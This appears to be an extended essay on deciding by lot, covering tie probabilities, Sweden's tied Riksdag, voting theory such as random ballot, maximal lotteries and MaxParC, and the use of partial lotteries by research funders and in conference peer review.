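Ties are common in committees and rare in elections. Suppose an even number of people, n, vote independently between two options, and each is equally likely to choose either. The chance of a tie is the number of ways to split them evenly between the options, divided by the 2ⁿ ways they could vote. For ten voters it is 252/1,024, or about 25 per cent. For larger groups it is close to √(2/(πn)), so quadrupling the number of voters roughly halves the chance of a tie.

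| Voters | Chance of a tie if each is 50% likely to choose A | If each is 51% likely to choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 350 | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

A slight preference for one side has no visible effect on how often a committee ties, but it prevents most ties in a large electorate. The 2,346 people who voted for McIsaac or McInnis would have tied about 1.6 per cent of the time if each had chosen between them at random. Across many seats and elections, a tie will happen somewhere before long.

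An odd number of members prevents ties only if everyone attends and votes. Members also seldom vote independently, and two blocs of equal size will tie whenever they disagree. Eight supervisors voting at random would tie 27 per cent of the time, but the eight in Prince Edward County, Virginia, tied repeatedly because the same four kept voting together.

Committees tie much more often than electorates, so most tie-breaking coin tosses probably happen in committees, but the evidence is anecdotal. The tosses in Prince Edward County are on record because the board met in public and a local newspaper was there. The two psychologists who had a coin tossed for the order of their names reported it themselves. A hiring committee that tossed a coin in private would have good reason to leave it out of the minutes, so the lack of records is poor evidence that such tosses are rare.

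Elster cites the historian Mark Kishlansky's account of English parliamentary elections before the Civil War, when communities tried to agree on their members without a contest because open rejection was a public dishonour. If too many candidates came forward, the local gentry might ask them to draw lots. In one county, two men were sure of seats but disagreed about who should be named first. The magistrates suggested that they draw lots with the sheriff the evening before, so that fortune would decide "without touch to either of your credit". A draw spares the loser a public rejection, but it also denies the winner a public endorsement. One candidate refused such an offer because people might think the voters had avoided choosing him because of rumours about him.

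### The lottery Riksdag

Sweden has the best-known case of a national parliament that decided tied votes by lot. Its parliament, the Riksdag, became a single chamber with 350 members in 1971. In the September 1973 election, the socialist bloc won 175 seats (156 for the Social Democrats and 19 for the Left Communists). The Centre Party, the Moderates and the People's Party also won 175 in total (90, 51 and 34). Whenever the two blocs disagreed and everyone voted with their own side, the vote was tied.

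A bill from the Swedish government (1920) contains two methods of breaking a tied vote. In the older one, officials set one ballot aside under seal and counted the rest. They opened the sealed ballot only if the others tied, and otherwise destroyed it unread. If 350 ballots were split 175–175, officials would count 349, and the side whose ballot was sealed would lose by one vote. If nobody knew whose ballot was sealed, the method was a lottery, even though nobody drew lots after the count.

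In the other method, the Speaker puts two identically rolled slips of paper into an urn, one marked yes and one marked no, and a member draws one. Konstitutionsutskottet (1959), a report by the Riksdag's constitutional committee, describes this as the rule since 1925. The committee was considering a motion by a member called Bengtson for an inquiry into ways of avoiding lots wherever possible. Some Swedish politicians were therefore unhappy with the method well before 1973, while it still decided far fewer questions.

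The Riksdag Act, as Pundit quotes it, makes drawing lots a last resort for breaking a tied final vote on a proposal. The Riksdag first postpones the matter and votes again. If that vote is also tied, the Speaker asks whether to send the matter back to committee, which happens if at least half of those voting support it. Otherwise, the Riksdag draws lots. If the matter does go back, the Riksdag votes once more after the committee has reconsidered it, and draws lots if there is another tie. Only a tie over which motion should serve as the counter-proposal goes straight to a lot.

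According to Pundit, lots decided more than 100 votes in the Riksdag between 1974 and 1976, including votes on legislation. In its own history of the period, the Riksdag gives no figure but says the parties usually tried to compromise instead of drawing lots. People still call the parliament of those years the "lottery Riksdag".

Breaking ties by lot probably encouraged compromise. Suppose one bloc wants a tax of 30 per cent, the other wants 20, and a lot will choose between them. Each side expects 25 per cent on average, so if both dislike uncertainty, both should prefer to agree on 25. If a tie left the existing tax of 20 per cent in place, the bloc that wanted 20 would have no reason to give way. A casting vote would have been worse still, since one bloc would have won every tied vote for three years. With fair draws, each bloc could expect to win about half the tied votes, though some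 may matter much more than others.

The lot also gave both blocs an incentive to propose motions. A party that brings five separate motions, each certain to tie, has a 97 per cent chance of winning at least one, whereas under the British Speaker's rule it would win none. A parliament that uses lots therefore has to stop members from bringing back the same question until they win the draw, or its laws could change back and forth without anyone changing their mind.

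Sweden cut the Riksdag from 350 seats to 349, starting with the 1976–77 session, so that the seats could not be split evenly between two blocs. It kept the lot for breaking ties caused by absences or abstentions. Voters now decide which bloc gets the odd seat, and with it every vote on which the blocs disagree, though the margin could be only a few hundred ballots.

### The coin that sent Italy to the final

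European football reformed its tie-break more thoroughly. On 5 June 1968, Italy and the Soviet Union were still level at 0–0 after extra time in a European Championship semi-final in Naples, and a coin toss sent Italy to the final. Italy drew the final with Yugoslavia and won the replay two days later. The sport's rule-makers approved penalty shoot-outs in 1970, and these have since replaced the coin toss in knockout matches.

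A coin toss was as fair to the Soviet players as any other method, in that both teams had the same chance. But supporters want the better team to win, and one team may be better even if neither scores in two hours of football. A shoot-out tests at least some of the skills of the game. The result is also partly luck, but it still depends on what the players did, so people can give reasons for it, as they prefer to in other decisions.

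Deciding drawn matches by coin toss can also affect how teams play. Suppose a weaker team that plays normally has a 20 per cent chance of winning, 40 per cent of losing and 40 per cent of drawing. Its chance of going through is 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 40 per cent. If it defends throughout, it might win 10 per cent of the time, lose 20 and draw 70, which raises its chance of going through to 45 per cent. Shoot-outs give teams the same incentive to defend if both take penalties equally well, so this is not a reason to prefer shoot-outs to a coin.

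Sweden made ties less likely, and football found another test to settle them. These two reforms suggest that people accept drawing lots to break a tie as long as ties are rare or little depends on the result. Virginia, however, made neither change after a draw protected a party's majority in 2018, perhaps because such an important tie is unlikely to happen there again soon.

### Equal claims and equal chances

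The case for a lot rests on fairness as well as on the defects of other methods. When people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, equal chances are the closest substitute for equal shares. Saint Augustine imagined two people asking for something that its owner could give to only one of them. If neither had the greater need or the stronger claim, he thought, the owner could not "act more justly than in choosing by lot".

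The philosopher John Broome extends this to claims of different strength. As Elster reports his view, fairness requires that each person's chance of receiving an indivisible good be proportional to the strength of their claim. Always giving the good to the person with the stronger claim would be unfair, because weaker claims should also count for something.

Some organisations have used weighted lotteries. West German medical schools rated applicants on a points system and gave each a chance of admission proportional to their points. American football had a supplementary draft for its 28 teams in which the champions' name went into the hat once and the last-placed team's name went in 28 times, so the champions had one chance in 406 of choosing first and the last-placed team had about one in 15.

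Elster tests Broome's view with a case in which twenty patients need a kidney and only ten kidneys are available. Ten of the patients are old and would live for five years with a new kidney, and ten are young and would live for twenty. If expected years of life measure the strength of a claim, each young patient should have four times the chance of each old one. With ten kidneys, each young patient would have a four in five chance and each old patient a one in five chance.

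The first difficulty with a weighted draw is that it may turn out badly. Suppose ten old patients are each paired with a young one, and each pair draws for one kidney, with the old patient having a 20 per cent chance. On average two old patients receive kidneys, but about 0.6 per cent of the time six or more do, so most of the kidneys go to people with the weaker claim. About 11 per cent of the time, no old patient gets one. Elster suggests stratifying the draw, which means setting aside two kidneys for the old and eight for the young and holding an equal draw within each group. Everyone's chance stays the same, but the number of kidneys each group receives is fixed.

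Elster still doubts that the stratified draw is fair, though he offers this conclusion tentatively. Two young patients will die so that two old ones can live for five years each, and he thinks the young patients would find this monstrously unjust. If the hospital has decided that need should determine who gets a kidney, it seems perverse to give one to somebody who needs it much less. The kidneys add 2 × 5 + 8 × 20 = 170 years of life under the stratified draw, compared with 200 if all ten go to the young.

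The objection is strong when the difference between claims is large, but it weakens as the difference shrinks. Suppose the older patients would live for nineteen years and the younger for twenty. Giving every kidney to the younger group instead of the older would gain only ten years in total, and the older patients would have no chance of a kidney because a doctor estimated that they would live one year less. In a weighted draw between one patient from each group, their chances would be 49 and 51 per cent. Under Broome's rule, patients' chances change gradually as their claims diverge, whereas under the deterministic rule a patient who falls even a day behind goes from an equal chance to none.

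Neither view gives much reason to object to drawing lots when claims are exactly equal. If there were eight kidneys and only the ten young patients, Elster and Broome could both accept an equal draw. They could still disagree about what the draw should equalise. Elster discusses a story by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg in which a boat will sink unless one of three people goes overboard. The captain has to stay because only he can navigate. If an injured old man goes, the remaining two have an 80 per cent chance of survival, but if a strong young man goes, the chance is only 50 per cent.

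Drawing straws gives the old man and the young man the same chance of staying in the boat, but different chances of surviving. The old man survives in ½ × 50 = 25 per cent of cases and the young man in ½ × 80 = 40 per cent. To equalise their chances of survival at about 31 per cent, the captain would have to hold a weighted lottery in which the old man stays with a probability of 8/13. Someone who believes in equal chances must therefore say whether they mean equal chances of getting a seat or of surviving.

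### When is a near-tie a tie?

An election has an exact winner because the rule is that the candidate with the most votes wins. Votes are not estimates of something else, so a lead of one is as good as a lead of a thousand, provided that the count is correct. If officials misread one ballot in 1,000 at random among 20,000, the margin between two candidates will typically be wrong by about nine votes (one standard deviation). A candidate who leads by nine would then have about a one in six chance of not really being ahead. The usual response is a recount, and Elster notes that American courts sometimes order a new election after a very close result.

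A reviewer's score is an estimate of something else, such as how good a researcher a candidate would be. Suppose a panel marks candidates out of 100, the marks have a standard deviation of 10, and the reviewers' random error has a standard deviation of 5. If the marks and errors follow the usual bell curve, someone who scores 81 has only about a 55 per cent chance of being better than someone who scores 80, so treating 81 as a clear win would be false precision. Compared with picking the higher scorer, a coin toss would lose less than half a point of quality on average, and it would give equal weight to two claims that nobody can reliably tell apart.

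Once a panel accepts this, it has to decide how close two marks must be to count as a tie. Two candidates will have exactly the same whole-number mark about 3 per cent of the time. If the panel also counts marks as tied when the difference between them is too small to be statistically significant by the usual standard, which here means less than about 14 points, about two-thirds of all pairs are ties. Chance would then settle most comparisons instead of a few awkward cases.

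That standard treats too many candidates as tied. A ten-point lead is too small to meet it, but is still evidence of a difference. The leading candidate has about an 89 per cent chance of being the better one, and tossing a coin would lose nearly four points of quality on average. Elster's test is better because it treats candidates as equal only if finding out more about them would not be worthwhile. The range of scores that count as tied is then narrow for a surgeon's post and wider for a small travel grant. A panel that values fairness could draw lots over a wider range, but it should accept that this lowers the average quality of its choices.

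Any band of tied marks has edges, and near-ties reappear there. If a panel counts marks within five points of each other as tied, 80 ties with 84 and 84 with 88, but 80 does not tie with 88. The panel therefore needs fixed limits, say from 80 to 89, and a candidate with 79 will complain that one point kept her out of the draw. Her complaint is weaker than it would be without a lottery. If ten candidates in the band compete for two places, the missing point deprives her of a 20 per cent chance, whereas under a strict ranking one point can deprive someone of the whole place. Points-based lotteries like the West German one avoid edges but admit some applicants with very low marks.

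Research funders that draw lots among similar proposals have to set the upper and lower limits of the draw in every competition. This also creates an opportunity for favouritism. A chair who knows that Carol has 79 can get her into the draw by arguing for a lower minimum mark. If Alice has 90, he can put her place at risk by arguing for a higher upper limit, so that she has to enter the draw too. A panel can prevent this by fixing the limits before anyone sees the marks.

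## Should votes be settled by lot when there is no tie?

Random ballot is a voting rule that uses chance even when one option is ahead. Everyone writes down a first choice, someone draws one ballot at random, and the option on it wins. If six of the ten members of a hiring committee vote for Alice and four for Carol, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of getting the job and Carol has a 40 per cent chance. Under majority rule, Alice would certainly get the job.

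Few people would call random ballot an improvement, but unlike most elections, it gives nobody a way to gain by misstating their preferences. Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that hardly any other rule has this property.

### Why nobody gains by lying

If a third candidate, Dan, joins Alice and Carol and the most votes win, a member who likes Dan best but expects him to come last does better to vote for whichever of the other two she prefers. Under random ballot she has no reason to hide her preference. Her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the result, so she should name her favourite. In a committee of ten, writing "Alice" instead of "Dan" would move a tenth of the probability of winning from her first choice to her second, whatever the other nine do.

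Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite had already shown, separately, that if a rule always picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and more than two options can win, then either someone can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences or one voter is a dictator who always gets her first choice.

Gibbard's 1977 theorem extends this to rules that use chance. Each voter ranks a finite list of options without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit and however strong her preferences are. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is equivalent to a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either only one voter's ballot has any effect or only two fixed options can win.

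A committee could draw two options from a hat and choose between them by majority vote. This method is strategyproof, because nobody gains by lying about their preference between two options. But with ten options, the one that would beat all the others has only a 20 per cent chance of being drawn, and everybody may prefer a third option to both of those drawn.

Gibbard credits the next step to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule must never choose an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. Then the only strategyproof rules pick a voter by lot and adopt her first choice. If every voter must also have the same chance of being picked, the only possible rule is random ballot.

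Using chance only to break ties therefore does not stop tactical voting. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms*, similarly found that rules that respect unanimity but do not leave "too much" to chance are either open to manipulation or dictatorial. The ban on ties in voters' rankings also matters, since real voters are often indifferent between options. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that if voters may rank options equally, no extension of random ballot is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

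### Majorities that lose

Random ballot gives voters a reason to be honest, but the result can go against what nearly all of them want. An option with 51 per cent support loses 49 per cent of the time, and one with 99 per cent support can lose to a fringe option that has 1 per cent. This happens only one time in a hundred, but a group that votes often should expect it eventually. If there were ten such fringe options, one of them would win 10 per cent of the time. Gibbard called random ballot "unattractive" and thought every rule his theorem allows was "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions.

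Random ballot also ignores second choices. Suppose three friends are planning a holiday together. Each has a favourite destination that is worth 10 to her and nothing to the other two, and the seaside is worth 8 to each of them. Under random ballot, each votes for her favourite and has an expected value of about 3.3. All three would be much better off at the seaside, but none has a reason to vote for it. Gibbard showed that other strategyproof rules have the same problem. With three or more options, the only strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery everyone likes less than some other lottery is dictatorship by one fixed voter.

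There is little evidence about what voters think of random ballot. Sewell (2025), in *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions*, reports from personal experience that most dislike it strongly, because they cannot tell whether the draw was honest and do not want minorities to have a chance of winning. Sewell, who supports random ballot, accepts only the first complaint. To address it, he proposes that each voter include a six-digit number of their choice on the ballot. The organiser adds up the numbers and feeds the last six digits of the total into a public computer program, which selects a ballot. Anyone with the full list of ballots can repeat the calculation.

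Nobody can know which number would help their side, as long as one other voter has picked a number at random and kept it secret. The scheme still needs an honest organiser, because someone who saw all the numbers first could add a ballot that changed the result. Publishing every ballot with its number would also let voters prove how they had voted, which would make votes easier to buy.

### Electing a legislature

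The case for random ballot is stronger when a country uses it many times at once. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed it for electing legislatures, with a separate draw in each district. Under majority rule, a party with 30 per cent support in each of 100 districts would win nothing if the other 70 per cent always backed a single rival. Under lottery voting, its expected total would be 0.3 × 100 = 30 seats. Each district contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the standard deviation across 100 districts is √21, or about 4.6 seats. The party would win between 21 and 39 seats about 96 per cent of the time.

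Small parties would get seats too. Amar calculates that a party with 5 per cent support everywhere has about a 90 per cent chance of winning between two and eight of the 100 seats, and less than a 0.6 per cent chance of winning none.

His main concern was American minorities, especially black voters, who could make up 40 per cent of a state and still be outnumbered in every district. Politicians can also draw district boundaries to produce this result. Under lottery voting, if districts have equal numbers of voters, the boundaries do not change the number of seats a party can expect, only how far the actual result may vary from it. If the 30 per cent party's supporters filled 30 districts and lived nowhere else, it would win exactly 30 seats.

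Amar also thinks representatives would work harder to win over new voters. He imagines one with 60 per cent support who could reach out to a neglected group. The attempt has a 90 per cent chance of raising her support by 30 points and a 10 per cent chance of lowering it by 30. Under majority rule she should not try, since 60 per cent already guarantees her the seat. Under lottery voting, trying would raise her chance of re-election from 60 per cent to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent.

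The averages are less reassuring when the parties are close. A party with 55 per cent support in every district would fail to win a majority about 18 per cent of the time in a 100-seat chamber, and less than 1 per cent of the time in a 600-seat one. A country could instead give parties seats in proportion to their national vote, so that the 30 per cent party would always get its 30 seats. Compared with that system, lottery voting adds a representative for each district and an incentive to vote honestly.

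Amar acknowledges that the lottery also has costs. A representative from a party with 5 per cent support would almost never be re-elected, so small parties would have less experienced members. Voters whose local candidate lost the draw would depend on representatives from other districts. He also worries that people might vote for themselves in the hope of winning a seat, and suggests excluding candidates with less than about 1 per cent of the vote. That would keep out most fringe winners but bring back tactical voting, because supporters of a candidate likely to miss the threshold would have a reason to choose someone else.

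None of this helps much when there is only one office to fill. A party with 30 per cent support has a 30 per cent chance of getting all the power and otherwise gets none. The standard deviation of its share is 46 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points in the 100-seat legislature. With four-year terms, it would take 400 years of elections for the party's average share to be as reliable as its share of seats in a single election to that legislature. Amar rejects lottery voting for state governors because, he says, an eccentric governor could paralyse the state, whereas one eccentric among fifty legislators can do little harm.

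He also rejects it for votes on bills, because the losers could keep reintroducing theirs, a risk the Riksdag also ran with tied votes. If every vote were settled by lot, even a bill with 10 per cent support would have an 88 per cent chance of passing within 20 attempts. A ban on repeats would be hard to enforce, because someone would have to decide how much a bill must change to count as new.

Nobody had ever used lottery voting when Amar wrote. The closest American examples he found were cities such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, where voters ranked candidates for the council. If a candidate had more votes than she needed to win, officials picked the surplus ballots at random and passed them on to those voters' next choices. Chance played a much smaller part there than in Amar's proposal. A method related to random ballot is common in sharing out goods, as when people draw lots for the order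 in which they choose rooms. The person drawn first gets the first choice of room but doesn't choose for everyone else.

### When majorities go in a circle

Majority rule can fail to produce a winner even without a tie, which gives voting theorists a different reason to use chance. Nine colleagues are choosing between three places for lunch. Four rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, A, B. A beats B by seven votes to two, a margin of 5. B beats C by six to three, a margin of 3. But C beats A by five to four, a margin of 1. Whichever place they choose, a majority would prefer another.

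A maximal lottery deals with this by assigning probabilities so that no option beats the lottery on average. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A, B and C get probabilities of 3/9, 1/9 and 5/9. We can check this by comparing each option with the lottery in turn.

| Challenger | Margin against A (3/9) | Margin against B (1/9) | Margin against C (5/9) | Expected margin |
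|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +5 | −1 | (0 + 5 − 5)/9 = 0 |
| B | −5 | 0 | +3 | (−15 + 0 + 15)/9 = 0 |
| C | +1 | −3 | 0 | (3 − 3 + 0)/9 = 0 |

Each of the three options has an expected margin of zero against the lottery. Any other lottery does too, because its margin is an average of theirs. Equal chances would not work, because A would then have an expected margin of (5 − 1)/3, or about 1.3. The inspector uses the same method against the thief. The maximal lottery is the best mixed strategy in a game where two players each name an option and the winner scores the majority margin.

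Random ballot would give quite different probabilities, with A at 4/9, B at 2/9 and C at 3/9. C has the highest probability in the maximal lottery because the only option that beats it is B, which loses heavily to A.

An option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote is a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always chooses it. If one of the two colleagues who ranked the places B, C, A moves A above C, A beats C by five to four and still beats B by seven to two. Any lottery that gives B or C some chance would then lose to A on average, so A must have a probability of 1. One voter has raised A's chance from a third to certainty, but a single vote can have just as large an effect under ordinary majority rule.

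Brandl and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries are also the only probabilistic rule that meets two conditions which no deterministic rule can meet together. The first is that if two groups voting separately would both accept the same result, they should also accept it when they vote together. The second is that adding a near-copy of an option, such as a second branch of the same café, should not change the chances of the other options, and the two branches should share the café's chance in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Random ballot fails the second condition, because only the voters who put the café first help to choose between its branches. Garrabrant (2022), who calls maximal lotteries "the best voting system you've probably never heard of", explains in *Voting Theory Introduction* that under deterministic rules which always elect a Condorcet winner, a candidate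 can lose because an extra supporter voted.

However, they do not remove the incentive to lie. Suppose one of the four colleagues who rank the places A, B, C pretends to prefer B to A. This cuts A's margin over B from 5 to 3, and the probabilities become 3/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 3/7 for C. By ranking her real favourite second, she raises its chance from 33 to 43 per cent and cuts her least favourite's from 56 to 43 per cent. Under random ballot, the same lie would lower A's chance from 4/9 to 3/9. Some incentive to lie is unavoidable in any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, because by Gibbard's theorem no such rule is strategyproof, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*.

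Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. The three friends would each rank the seaside second, so it beats each of the other destinations by two votes to one and the maximal lottery chooses it. That is a good result if the seaside is worth 8 to each of them. If it is worth only 2, the rankings and the result are the same, but all three would prefer a random ballot, which has an expected value of 3.3. Garrabrant has proposed a more elaborate rule that accounts for the strength of preferences, though when he introduced it he could not prove that it always gives a result.

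### Lunch and the presidency

Brandl and colleagues think people's willingness to accept such lotteries depends largely on how much randomness they involve and how often the group votes. Maximal lotteries use chance far less often than random ballot, which leaves the result to chance in almost every election. With two candidates, a maximal lottery uses chance only if they tie. With more candidates, it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner, and real elections usually seem to have one. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies which concluded that majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread.

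Cycles are more likely when there are many options. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98 per cent of the time with three options, but only 59 per cent with fifty. Even when there are many options, the lottery rarely includes many of them. Across several models with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of being chosen.

When votes are frequent, the results average out. If the nine colleagues use their lottery on 225 working days, they can expect to eat at A about 75 times, at B 25 times and at C 125 times, and the actual figures will rarely differ by more than 15. Nobody has to put up with a bad lunch for long. The colleagues can also store their rankings and change them only when their tastes change.

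A presidential election is a single draw whose result lasts for years. Brandl and colleagues expect that many people would consider a lottery for the US presidency a failure of deliberative democracy. The example of the nine colleagues suggests why, since B has a one in nine chance of winning although seven of the nine prefer A. If B became president, those seven could not expect a different result the next day, and it would be little comfort that the lottery had been unbeatable before the draw. A country could reasonably accept the rule because cycles are rare, but it would have to be willing to use the lottery if one occurred.

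A group that makes the same decision repeatedly can approximate the maximal lottery without a computer. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a method using an urn of balls, each labelled with a place to eat. Every day a randomly chosen colleague draws two balls and picks the place she prefers, and everyone eats there. She relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both back. Occasionally somebody relabels a random ball with a random place, so that no place disappears for good. Brandl and Brandt prove that, if the urn is large and these random changes are rare, the share of days spent at each place settles close to its probability in the maximal lottery.

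Everyone can watch the draw, and nobody has to rank all the options. A colleague who cares only about today's lunch has no reason to lie, though one who thinks ahead might try to influence what is left in the urn. The method may need a great many balls and rounds to work well, and the group may choose some poor lunches before then. It is no use for a decision the group makes only once.

### The threat of a lottery

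The possibility of a random decision can also encourage people to compromise, so that they rarely need to decide by chance. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) aim to give each group of voters power in proportion to its size without choosing the winner at random most of the time.

In a hypothetical vote, 60 people want X and 40 want Y. Each side values its favourite at 1 and the other side's at 0, but both value a compromise, Z, at 0.8. Under majority rule, the 60 can impose X and have no reason to discuss Z. Under random ballot, the X voters can expect only 0.6 and the Y voters 0.4, so everyone would be better off with Z. But nobody votes for Z, because a voter who did would exchange a 1 per cent chance of her favourite for a 1 per cent chance of the compromise and get nothing in return.

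Heitzig and Simmons solve this by letting voters make conditional promises. In their method, MaxParC (Maximal Partial Consensus), voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 counts as approval if fewer than 13 per cent of voters do not approve of the option. Once the approvals are settled, someone draws a ballot at random. The winner is whichever option approved on that ballot has the most approval overall.

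In the example, each voter can rate her favourite at 100, Z at 1 and the other side's favourite at 0. A rating of 1 means that she approves of Z only if fewer than 1 per cent of voters refuse to, which among 100 voters means that nobody refuses. If everyone votes this way, all 100 approve of Z. It then has more approval than X or Y, so it wins whichever ballot is drawn. If a single voter rates Z at 0 instead, the others no longer approve of it, and the result is again a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of X and a 40 per cent chance of Y. A member of the larger group who did this would cut her expected value from 0.8 to 0.6.

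This threat works only if the promises are strict enough. If everyone else had rated Z at 2, they would still approve of it after one person refused. She would then have a 1 per cent chance of her favourite and a 99 per cent chance of Z, worth 0.802 to her in total, so she would gain slightly by refusing.

The threat also depends on the size of each group. If X had 90 supporters, they could expect 0.9 from the lottery and would reject Z, which is worth only 0.8 to them. A larger majority can therefore demand a better compromise, but it still cannot ignore the minority. Heitzig and Simmons prove that, in situations like this one, if everyone prefers a full compromise to the lottery, no group of voters can make all its members better off by abandoning that compromise. But the voters have to find the compromise first. If they all support only their favourites, no voter can improve the outcome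 alone, and the lottery decides.

Heitzig and Simmons compared ten voting methods in over 2.5 million simulated decisions, with voters who ranged from lazy to highly strategic. They measured randomness by entropy, which is zero when the result is certain and rises as the probabilities become more even. MaxParC produced about 60 per cent as much entropy as random ballot. Its most likely winner had, on average, a probability of about 65 per cent, so chance still strongly influenced the result.

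Heitzig and Simmons also measured satisfaction, from 0 per cent if a voter got her least preferred option to 100 per cent if she got her favourite. It averaged about 67 per cent under four common majority methods, 61 per cent under MaxParC and 57 per cent under random ballot. They consider this a small loss in return for fairness. Under range voting, the option with the highest total score wins. In more than three-quarters of cases, the gap between the average and the worst-off voter under that method was at least seven times the average loss from switching to MaxParC. However, these figures measure the satisfaction a voter can expect before the draw, and a minority that loses a single important draw is no better off than one that a majority has outvoted.

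For this reason, Heitzig and Simmons mainly recommend their method for everyday decisions. They say few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should make all the household's decisions. In their view, tossing a coin for each small decision would be better, and a method that usually led the couple to agree would be better still. They also suggest using their method to set shares of a budget or of parliamentary seats, so that nobody would need to draw a ballot.

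In most of the simulated decisions, a majority of voters preferred the results of the majority methods, as expected, since those methods give majorities what they want. This makes reform difficult. Sewell blames the same problem for Britain's failure to replace its electoral system, because the majority also decides whether to replace it. A group that chooses its voting rule by majority vote will probably not choose one that uses lotteries unless most of its members expect to be in the minority fairly often.

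## What happens when research funders and universities use lotteries?

The best evidence on how lotteries work in practice comes from research funders, some of which have awarded grants partly by lot since 2013. Academic selection is a good test because reviewers often disagree, many proposals are close in quality, and panels spend a lot of time trying to choose between them. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) quotes a UK government report's prediction that panellists will waste less time on close cases if they can "agree to disagree" and leave the result to chance.

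NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice measured reviewers' disagreement by sending the same papers to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed about 23 per cent of the papers. According to Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026), one committee accepted 206 of the 882 papers and the other accepted 195, but only 99 were accepted by both. A paper that one committee accepted therefore had about an even chance of being accepted by the other. The first experiment, with 166 papers in 2014, gave much the same result. Huang notes that nobody has measured the disagreement directly since 2021.

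In 2014, two NeurIPS committees agreed on whether to accept about 74 per cent of papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) calculates that they would have agreed on about 64 per cent if each had accepted 23.5 per cent at random. A high score is therefore some evidence that a paper is good, and disagreement among reviewers does not by itself justify ignoring their scores.

By early November 2026, reviewers for ICLR 2027, another machine learning conference, had written 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that this took 188 working years. The paper's simulation accepts the top 32 per cent of papers by average first-round score. If fresh reviewers repeated the process, only 47 per cent of the accepted papers would get in again, compared with 32 per cent if the conference accepted papers at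 random. About a fifth of the simulated papers tied at the cut-off score, so the simulation chose among them at random.

The simulation leaves out authors' replies and later discussion, which also affect real acceptances. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that giving each paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take about 50 more working years but raise the share of accepted papers that really belong in the top 32 per cent only from 58.5 to 60.8 per cent.

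### Where the draw comes in

The simplest design is a draw among all proposals that pass a quality threshold. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used it since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are worth NZ$150,000 each and support ideas that might transform a field. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants submit six pages without their names. Three panel members each judge whether the idea is potentially transformative and could work, and the application enters the draw if at least two say yes. The council then gives each application in the draw a random number in a spreadsheet and funds them from the smallest number up until the money runs out.

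Reviewers still made most of the decisions. Between 2013 and 2019 they rejected 308 of the 394 applications, while 30 lost in the draw and 56 won. In 2013, only 3 of the 17 applications that passed the panel won. In 2016 and 2018 the council funded every application that passed, so the draw made no difference.

The British Academy has used a similar design since 2022 for its Small Research Grants of about £10,000. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that about 60 per cent of applications pass the quality threshold set by the Academy's Fellows and enter the draw. The Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026) records 456 of these grants for the year. About 1,100 people applied in the latest round before the trial was extended. If each of the two rounds in a year has that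 many applicants, someone who passes the threshold has roughly a one in three chance of getting a grant.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a lottery only for proposals near the funding line. From reviewers' scores, it estimates each proposal's quality and a range that probably contains the true quality (Goldberg et al., 2025). Suppose five proposals compete for two grants, with estimates of 5.2, 4.6, 4.5, 4.4 and 3.6, each give or take 0.3. The second-highest estimate, 4.6, becomes the provisional funding line. The first proposal gets a grant because its range (4.9 to 5.5) is entirely above the line, and the last gets nothing because its range (3.3 to 3.9) is entirely below. The other three ranges include 4.6, so each of those proposals has a one in three chance of winning the second grant by lottery.

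Since 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has chosen some of the projects in its "Experiment!" programme, which supports risky ideas, by lot. In one draw, after its experts had made their selection, the foundation used a lottery drum to pick an equal number of additional projects.

The draw can also come before the review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied Freiraum, a German programme for new ideas in university teaching. In 2024 applicants first sent a summary of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation running the programme drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible summaries and invited those applicants to submit full proposals. It received 461 proposals and funded 152 after peer review. Every funded proposal had reviewers' approval, but the draw eliminated more than nine in ten ideas before any reviewer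 saw them.

The European Research Council probably does not use lotteries, although Goldberg and colleagues list it in both their papers as a funder that does. The article they cite is titled "Peer review not perfect but still the best system that we have". Luebber and colleagues describe the council's process as two stages of expert review. A panel reads a five-page synopsis of each proposal, and reviewers read the full proposal only if the synopsis passes.

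### Who applies and who wins

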